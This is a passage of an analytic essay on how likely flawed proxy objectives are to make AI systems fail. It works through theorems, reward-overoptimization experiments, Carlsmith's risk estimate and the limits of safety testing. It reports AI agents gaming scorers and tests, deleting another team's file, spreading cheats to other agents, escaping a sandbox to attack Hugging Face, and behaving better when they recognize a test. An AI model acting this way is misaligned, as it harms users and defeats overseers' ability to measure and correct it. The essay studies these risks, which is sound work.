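These theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't give the probability that training produces one. They call the spiked function in their continuous proof unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The railway example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose training scores three of the four states correctly and gives the remaining one, picked at random, a random score between 0 and 1. Every proxy made this way passes a test with β = 1/4, which is loose enough that the catastrophic proxy also passes. But the agent causes a crash only if the error falls on the crash state (1 chance in 4) and the random score is above 0.9 (1 chance in 10), so the probability of a crash is 1 in 40.

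| What the agent chooses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 75% |
| Only train 2 turns | 20% |
| Only train 1 turns | 2.5% |
| Crash | 2.5% |

The average true value is 0.825, compared with 0.9 for a perfect proxy. Just over half of the shortfall comes from the agent choosing the second-best setting, and 30 percent comes from crashes. A 2.5 percent chance of a crash would obviously be unacceptable on a real railway, whatever the average value.

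The odds get much worse as the number of errors grows. Suppose the best correctly scored state still has 0.9, and *m* bad states each get an independent random score between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them stay below 0.9 is 0.9^*m*, so a bad state wins with probability 1 − 0.9^*m*:

| Wrongly scored bad states (*m*) | Chance that a bad state wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.99% |

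A railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. A proxy that is right about 99.99 percent of them is wrong about roughly 100. If those are all bad settings, the agent is almost certain to choose one of them. This is the strongest argument for pessimism about learned proxies. The agent picks the highest-scoring option, so a tiny error rate across a huge number of options can be enough to cause a bad outcome.

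Finding and fixing errors helps less than one might hope. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a failure once someone has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the example, fixing 90 of the 100 errors still leaves a 65 percent chance that a bad state wins.

Both assumptions behind these figures may be wrong. First, the scores might be less extreme. If a wrong score beats the best correct one only once in a million times, 100 errors give a bad state a 0.01 percent chance of winning, and it takes a million errors to raise the chance to about 63 percent. Second, the errors might not be independent. If all 100 bad states get the same random score because of one underlying mistake, the chance drops back to 10 percent. A neural network tends to give similar scores to similar outcomes, so its errors probably come in clusters, and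 the number of clusters may matter more than the number of wrong outcomes.

To show that a particular proxy is probably bad, we therefore need evidence about how many separate mistakes it makes on bad outcomes and how often such a mistake is large enough to give a bad outcome the highest score. Only outcomes that the AI could find and bring about should count. A measured error rate doesn't provide any of this evidence.

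Assuming that training favors simple functions isn't enough to get a useful probability from theory, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues cite some evidence for such a bias and consider it a natural starting point. But in a programming language with a one-letter command for "reward crashes", the catastrophic railway proxy would count as very simple. By choosing the language, one can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. To make a useful estimate, one would need to know which functions are simple for the particular training process, and the general theory doesn't specify that.

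### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues take a different approach that does lead to a statement about averages. They treat human preferences and the AI's surroundings as random and ask how much the proxy must reveal about those preferences for a very capable maximizer to reach the safety threshold on average. Their answer is a lower bound:

*I* ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *b*)

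*I* is the mutual information between the true objective and the proxy, measured here in bits. It is how much the proxy reveals about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys those wishes in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least *I* bits long, whether it is computer code or a set of human choices.

*V* is the threshold for catastrophe, and *b* is the lower baseline, slightly above what a capable agent achieves on average with an unrelated objective. *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability *V* to one that lands heads with probability *b*:

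*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the first term is about 4.5 and the second about −0.5, so *D* is about 4 bits. *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about ten bits, but fewer are enough here because the threshold only requires an average of 0.5.

The last quantity, *a*, is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the situations the agent might face. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

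Attainability matters because the designer has to fix the objective before knowing what will be possible. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example in which outcomes fall at random into 1/*a* groups and only one group is attainable. If *a* is one in a thousand, there are 1,000 groups. The designer doesn't know which one the AI will face, so in a large share of them, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy has to be good. Each group requires about 4 bits, or about 4,000 in total.

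The same calculation for other values shows which assumption does most of the work:

| Baseline *b* | *D* | *a* = one in ten | *a* = one in a million | *a* = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 bits | 2 bits | 200,000 bits | 200 billion bits |
| 0.001 | 4 bits | 40 bits | 4 million bits | 4 trillion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9 bits | 90 bits | 9 million bits | 9 trillion bits |

The requirement roughly doubles when safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer (second row to third), but it becomes a million times larger when outcomes become a million times less attainable.

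Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. If a program picks pairs of outcomes and people say which they prefer, each answer supplies at most one bit, so designers would need at least four million answers. Four trillion bits would take about 500 answers from every person alive. But a language model has also learned a great deal from human writing about what people want, and that information counts toward the total.

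When every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the bound also limits the probability of success. With a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, a proxy with 100,000 bits of information about human preferences has at most a 3 percent chance of leading to a safe outcome. The limit is about 17 percent with 1 million bits, 50 percent with 4 million, and about 86 percent with 8 million. A proxy with plenty of information about human preferences can still fail if that information is about the wrong things.

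Under the assumptions, any method that produces proxies with too little information gives bad results on average, which is a stronger result than showing that a catastrophic proxy exists. The bound applies to an agent capable enough to find the best available way of maximizing the proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than the status quo with a proxy that contains very little information.

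### Are safe outcomes really that hard to specify?

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be impractical to meet for a coding agent like the one that runs the power grid. An outcome there is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, including every request and every log file. Specifying one record might take terabytes. Any particular record is also almost impossible to bring about, so a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

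The estimate of terabytes for *D* is questionable, because it takes that much data to single out one exact record, while *D* depends on how hard it is to find any safe record. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. A terabyte would be needed only if safe records were as rare as one in 2 raised to the power of 8 trillion. They might be that rare among all possible strings of data, since nearly all of those are noise. It is much less obvious that they are that rare among the records a working power grid could produce.

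The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one outcome is good would then not help predict the value of another, even if the two differed only in whether a light flickered on Tuesday or Wednesday. Human values aren't independent in this way, and a reward model is useful because it can apply what it has learned to similar cases.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version that divides outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the chance that a capable agent could reach the most attainable cell through any of its outcomes.

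They argue that this doesn't help much. In their illustration, each policy leads to one definite outcome, and similar outcomes are attainable in the same situations, so if the agent can't reach one outcome in a cell, it can't reach any of the others. A cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same situations. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If they are all attainable in the same situations, the agent can reach the cell in one situation in a million, and the requirement stays at about 4 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach the cell in about one situation in a thousand, and the requirement falls to about 4,000 bits. With a million independent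 outcomes in the cell, it falls to about 6 bits.

Real cases probably lie in between, and broad descriptions of outcomes favor the optimists. An exact log of next year's electricity use is practically unattainable, but a competent agent can achieve "the lights stay on and the safety limits stay in place" in almost any year. The formula uses the most attainable cell, so one dependable option like this lowers the bound to a few bits. With a bound that low, the theorem no longer shows that a safe objective is hard to write, though it may still be hard.

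But a broad description may cover outcomes of very different value, and then the second theorem doesn't apply. "Few outages and passing test scores" is broad and easy to attain, but it includes the case where the agent has loosened the sensor limits and altered the simulator. Designers could split the description to exclude that case, and split it again when someone thinks of another. Each split makes the outcomes within a description more alike in value but can also make the description harder to attain, which raises the bound. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how finely people must divide outcomes to separate every disaster from the good outcomes, and nobody has measured this for a real system.

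## What happens when AI systems are trained on flawed objectives?

The theorems show that a proxy can fail, but not how often proxies do. One way to estimate how often is to use a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out badly. Researchers have been training AI systems on deliberately flawed objectives for years, and some have counted the failures.

### Nine proxies in four simulations

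Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for four simulations: the traffic and epidemic models, an insulin controller for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior toward higher scores. The largest neural networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They counted a proxy as failing if true reward fell as the networks grew.

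Five of the nine proxies failed. In four of those, results worsened suddenly because agents above a certain size behaved differently from smaller ones. One example is the large models that stopped the car on the highway ramp. In the epidemic simulation, larger models imposed social distancing earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low but did political damage, which the proxy didn't include.

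Two of the nine verdicts are debatable. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive, and many patients would call that a success. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement passed when Pan and colleagues varied network size, but true reward fell when they trained an agent for longer. The failure rate would be 44 percent if only the insulin verdict were changed to a success, and 67 percent if only the Atari verdict were changed to a failure. Even if all the verdicts are right and the nine proxies are a random sample, five failures out of nine are compatible with a true rate from about 27 to 81 percent.

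Checking whether the proxy was correlated with the true reward would not have identified the bad proxies. In most of the simulations, the two rewards tended to rise and fall together from one run to the next, even in fully trained agents that were exploiting the proxy.

### Random proxies in small worlds

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues built proxies from random reward functions instead of choosing them by hand. The title refers to the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They used small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees, and worlds in which each action had random effects. In each world, they drew two reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, which ranged from nearly faithful to nearly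 unrelated to the true reward. They then optimized each proxy at 27 different strengths.

True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, counting even the smallest falls. The figure also depends on the mix of proxies, and proxies closer to the true rewards would have produced fewer falls.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which to move. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, following it through the interior raises both rewards. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may lower true reward. Stronger optimization brings the path to more faces, and each one is another chance for a fall. (Karwowski and colleagues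 also derive a rule for stopping before any fall can begin.)

### Where the curve turns in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as the model is optimized against a proxy. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

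They optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the model's outputs from the base policy, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fit the gold score:

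Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score over the base policy. Roughly, α is how much optimization helps at the start, and β is how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, the gold score falls as the proxy score rises, which is overoptimization.

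In best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so *d* follows from the number of answers. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score changes like this:

| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
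| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten answers give over 70 percent of the greatest possible gain. The score doesn't return to its starting level until *d* is twice its value at the peak, which here takes about 200 billion answers. Optimizing a proxy well past the peak can therefore still leave things better than before. Whether that counts as failure depends on the success threshold.

The turning point is harder to predict for reinforcement learning because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. Raising the ratio from 3 to 4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 nats to about 400, but moves the best-of-*n* peak only from 2.25 nats to 4. A modest error in the fitted values could lead a developer to stop training far too late.

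Gao and colleagues made one successful prediction in advance. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gold scores for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the more capable model didn't overoptimize sooner, though these were the only two sizes tested.

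Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would bring smaller gains than the proxy score suggests, but it would never lower the gold score.

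*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit the results from these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

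None of these curves shows how often a simple proxy gives good outcomes. If β is positive, every proxy eventually becomes harmful, so the outcome depends on whether the system stops optimizing before then.

### Cheating by current models

Most recent measurements record how often finished models cheat on tasks, whatever objective their developers used in training. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models, which measures the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another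 team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The overall range is still very wide, and more capable models don't always cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes an explanation from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on its capability.

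The ranking also depends on the test. AISI gave models cybersecurity exercises and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in those exercises, but METR, a research organization that also tests models, detected more cheating by it than by any public model METR had evaluated before, according to Forkast.

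A model's rate of reward hacking can change even when the model and the type of task stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

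When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

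Agents also cheated when they had no teammate. Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without anyone planting it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and a quarter reported the cheating.

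### Which rate applies to a new proposal?

Suppose someone proposes an AI that maximizes a government's approval ratings. Its objective is flawed, like those of the agents in Pan and colleagues' study, which suggests a failure rate of 56 percent. The objective also partly matches what people want, like the mixtures in Karwowski and colleagues' study, which suggests 19 percent. If the system is a language model, its rate in Gray Swan's tests could be 0.8 percent or 62.8 percent. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use.

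Some of these rates measure different things: Pan and colleagues counted proxies, while Gray Swan counted runs. A deployed system runs many times. If a model cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs is 55 percent. But cheating may be concentrated in a few kinds of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also cheat in 0.8 percent of runs overall, and a user whose work never resembled that scenario would see no cheating.

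Whichever class one chooses, several biases affect the estimate, and they don't all push the same way.

Experimenters often pick cases where they expect trouble, so their failure rates are too high for an ordinary proposal. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game in 88 percent of runs. It was playing a chess engine it couldn't beat, and it never won fairly. Vaid's problems also had no honest way to pass every test. These rates measure what a model does when honest success is impossible, so they are weak evidence about tasks it can do properly. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this bias by using random proxies, but a designer who thinks about an objective should do better than a random draw. On the other hand, their worlds have a few hundred states at most and offer far fewer strange ways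 to score well than the real world does, which lowers their failure rate.

Most known failures do little damage, so counting all of them overstates the chance of catastrophe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, only some of which involve reward hacking. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. But the ratings suggest that the rate of seriously harmful cheating is much lower than the overall cheating rate.

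That correction can go too far, since many failures are harmless only because the agent has little power. Faisal recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. They were only trying to get a better test score. So 3.4 percent is too low an estimate of the chance that a much more powerful system's failure would be severe.

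In the training experiments, the researchers could always measure the true objective, so they could see when it peaked and when it fell. A developer working with real human values often can't, so results at the peak overstate what that developer would achieve. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of neural network for the gold and proxy models, which may also make their results too optimistic. They warn that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model better than it would match people. Developers can't reliably find failures by asking the model, either. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

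Tests can also miss cheating if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Forkast reports that in one evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to work out what the testers were measuring and adapt to it. Its guess was completely wrong in about 70 percent of the samples examined. A model that guessed better could cheat far less in tests than in ordinary use.

Sudden changes in behavior make extrapolation from weaker systems too optimistic. In the traffic and epidemic simulations, someone who tested only the smaller models would have found little wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each new agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they report in detail did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found are evidence against such sudden changes.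 However, increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 60,000 raised the KL divergence only from about 6 nats to 10, and none of the models could manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

There is good evidence that an error in an objective doesn't always ruin the result. Developers train today's language models with imperfect rewards, and the models are useful enough that companies give them real work. The best of them cheat in fewer than 1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. Even in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose through a long stretch of optimizing a flawed proxy before it fell.

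Developers tested released models, corrected faults and dropped versions that went wrong, so a success rate based only on those models is too high for an objective that nobody has tried. It may be about right for a new coding assistant that will go through the same process. A sensible starting point for that assistant is the cheating rate of the model it uses, measured on similar tasks, and alongside other agents if it will work with them.

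No past case closely resembles a very capable system that maximizes approval ratings and that nobody can correct afterwards. The 56 percent rate that Pan and colleagues found is probably the closest comparison, because it describes what happens to a fixed proxy as the optimizer gets stronger. Their choice of proxies makes that rate too high, but other features of the experiments push it too low, since the strongest optimizer they tested was a small neural network in a simulation and they could measure everything that mattered. Only the underestimate gets worse as systems become more capable, so the further a proposed system is beyond those in the experiments, the less reason there is to go below 56 percent.

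## How can the evidence be combined into a probability?

A failure rate from past experiments doesn't account for what is different about a new proposal. One way to account for those differences is to break success into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. For a simple proxy, the main steps are that the AI learns to pursue the proxy, that the proxy is good enough for a system of the intended capability, and that people catch serious errors in time.

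People need to catch errors only when there are some, so these chances shouldn't all be multiplied together. Suppose the AI has a 70 percent chance of learning the proxy, and the proxy then has a 60 percent chance of being good enough. The AI succeeds without help 42 percent of the time. If people would catch half of the failures in time, outcomes would be good in another 29 percent of cases, for a total of 71 percent. Multiplying all three figures would give only 21 percent, because it treats human correction as necessary even when the AI succeeds without it.

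A rescue that merely restores the status quo counts as success only by a low standard.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, for the chance that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
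|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
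| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the figure to more than 10 percent. The estimate ranges from about 0.1 percent with low figures for every premise to about 40 percent with high ones, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on mood. If we take it for granted that people can build such systems and have strong reasons to do so, the first two premises drop out and the 5 percent figure roughly doubles to 10 percent.

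Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticized arguments of this form under the name "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any step a probability above 90 percent, so adding steps lowers the result almost automatically. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent. People also find it hard to estimate each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already happened.

The second error can be large. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if alignment is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. Each step on its own has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step succeeds, alignment is probably easy, so the second step has an 82 percent chance. If that succeeds too, the third has an 89 percent chance. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 percent gives the correct probability that all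 three succeed, 36.5 percent.

This bias lowers the estimate for whichever outcome is broken into many steps. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of steps toward catastrophe, so extra steps make catastrophe look less likely, and multiplying steps toward success has the same effect on success. A useful check is to estimate both probabilities separately and see whether they add up to 100 percent.

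Carlsmith acknowledges these biases, and also that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, which might raise the estimate by a percentage point or two. One reply is that a shorter argument has its own bias, because it can hide how many conditions an outcome requires. Some outcomes do require many, and a flaw in one method doesn't make another better. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation, since Carlsmith already had the longer argument in mind and was trying to keep the figures consistent.

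### Will the AI learn the proxy?

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Gillen (2024) take the most pessimistic view of the first step. They consider AI that can carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer. They argue that nobody can list the actions for such a project in advance, so people have to specify the outcome and let the AI decide how to reach it. The AI will meet obstacles unlike any in its training, and to get past them it must steer persistently toward an outcome. It must also learn new facts and skills along the way, which may change how it behaves.

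But today's training methods adjust only an AI's outward behavior, so its goal is as ambiguous as that of the agent trained to collect the coin. For example, an AI might come to value something that was only a means to the intended goal, or behave well to get through training. Barnett and Gillen conclude that such an AI will by default pursue goals nobody intended.

They are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but think some sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change the conclusion dramatically. Like the theorems about catastrophic proxies, the argument doesn't establish how often training would produce an unintended goal. It also applies much less to systems that do routine work under supervision.

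Optimists answer that developers don't have to succeed the first time. They can learn from failures they survive, just as engineers change their designs after a bridge falls. They can also use a well-behaved model to help check a slightly more capable successor.

Repeated attempts can help a great deal. Suppose only 10 percent of training runs produce the intended goal, but developers detect 90 percent of the bad results and start again. Out of 100 runs, 10 are good and 9 are bad but undetected, so the system they release has a 10 in 19 chance of being good, or about 53 percent. If they detect only half of the bad results, 45 go undetected and the chance drops to 18 percent.

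So the optimistic answer depends mostly on detecting failures. It is convincing for visible, limited failures, such as a chatbot that insults people, but less convincing for a misaligned model that helps to build its successor, because that model could pass on its own goals long before anyone saw any damage.

### Four criteria in place of one number

A single probability can hide which step is weak. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses each proposal on four separate criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from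 advanced AI.

One of the proposals is to train agents in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then have people inspect the agents' inner workings with transparency tools. Another, imitative amplification, is to train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, repeat this with each improved model, and check the results from time to time.

| Criterion | Simulated world with transparency tools | Imitative amplification with checks |
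|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Uncertain: agents may learn to cooperate with one another but not with people | Depends on the people whom the model imitates |
| Inner alignment | Tools may catch simple errors, but probably not a model that tries to trick them | Depends on catching deception as soon as it starts |
| Training competitiveness | Realistic worlds could be expensive | Probably good for reasoning, less so for fine motor control |
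| Performance competitiveness | Hard to build a world that teaches every useful skill | Good if people can always split hard problems into easier ones |

For a crude proxy, inner alignment corresponds to the AI learning the proxy, and outer alignment to the proxy being good enough. The other two criteria affect whether anyone will use the proposal. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is safe in itself but doesn't change the existing risk, which an estimate of safety alone would miss.

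The drawback is that the four criteria don't give an overall verdict unless someone decides how much each one matters. Without that decision, they give no way to choose between a safe method that few developers can afford and a cheaper one that is somewhat riskier.

### What a clean test record is worth

Testing gives a number more directly. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent.

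That bound applies to each use, so a system that people use thousands of times needs a much lower one. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need to run three million trials without a failure.

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 1 percent, a run of 300 clean trials would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the system is safe. To get a probability, testers must also decide how likely each failure rate was before the trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should then change those probabilities. If testers start with two equally likely harm rates, 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts raises the probability of the lower rate to 93 percent. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same clean run raises it only to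 56 percent.

More skilled testing can provide stronger evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so one failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. An ordinary test distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to raise the odds as much.

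All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how well a very realistic test predicts behavior after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted various kinds of misbehavior. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking. They predicted it in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but it occurred in 35.2, 21 times as many.

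That miss came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce. Someone with a 1 percent bound from a test this realistic should still probably allow for 2 to 5 percent in real use. With less realistic tests, the format alone can change the result a lot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats.

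The bound is even less useful if the system recognizes the tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the text showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 percent in real conversations. The method sometimes produces false statements, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between tests and real use is large.

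A system's ability to recognize a test matters if it changes what the system does. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model schemes, meaning that it secretly works against its developers, in 5 percent of tests but 25 percent of real cases. The model appears to meet a limit of 10 percent but actually exceeds it, and averaging over more tests won't reveal the difference. Testers can't apply a standard correction either, because according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments found that the effect of recognizing a test varies in size and direction from model to model.

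A small calculation shows what is left of the 300 clean trials. Suppose that before testing there are three possibilities:

| What the system does | Before testing | After 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended objective and passes every trial | 60% | 80% |
| Pursues another objective and fails 5 percent of trials | 25% | almost 0% |
| Pursues another objective but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test | 15% | 20% |

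The clean record practically rules out the second possibility. But the other two would produce the same clean record, so testing can't distinguish them and their ratio stays at four to one. The chances of a good system and of a system that hides its failures both rise. Another three million trials of the same kind would change neither probability.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Every estimate so far depends on an argument that might be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

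*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

*X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, the total probability of a catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

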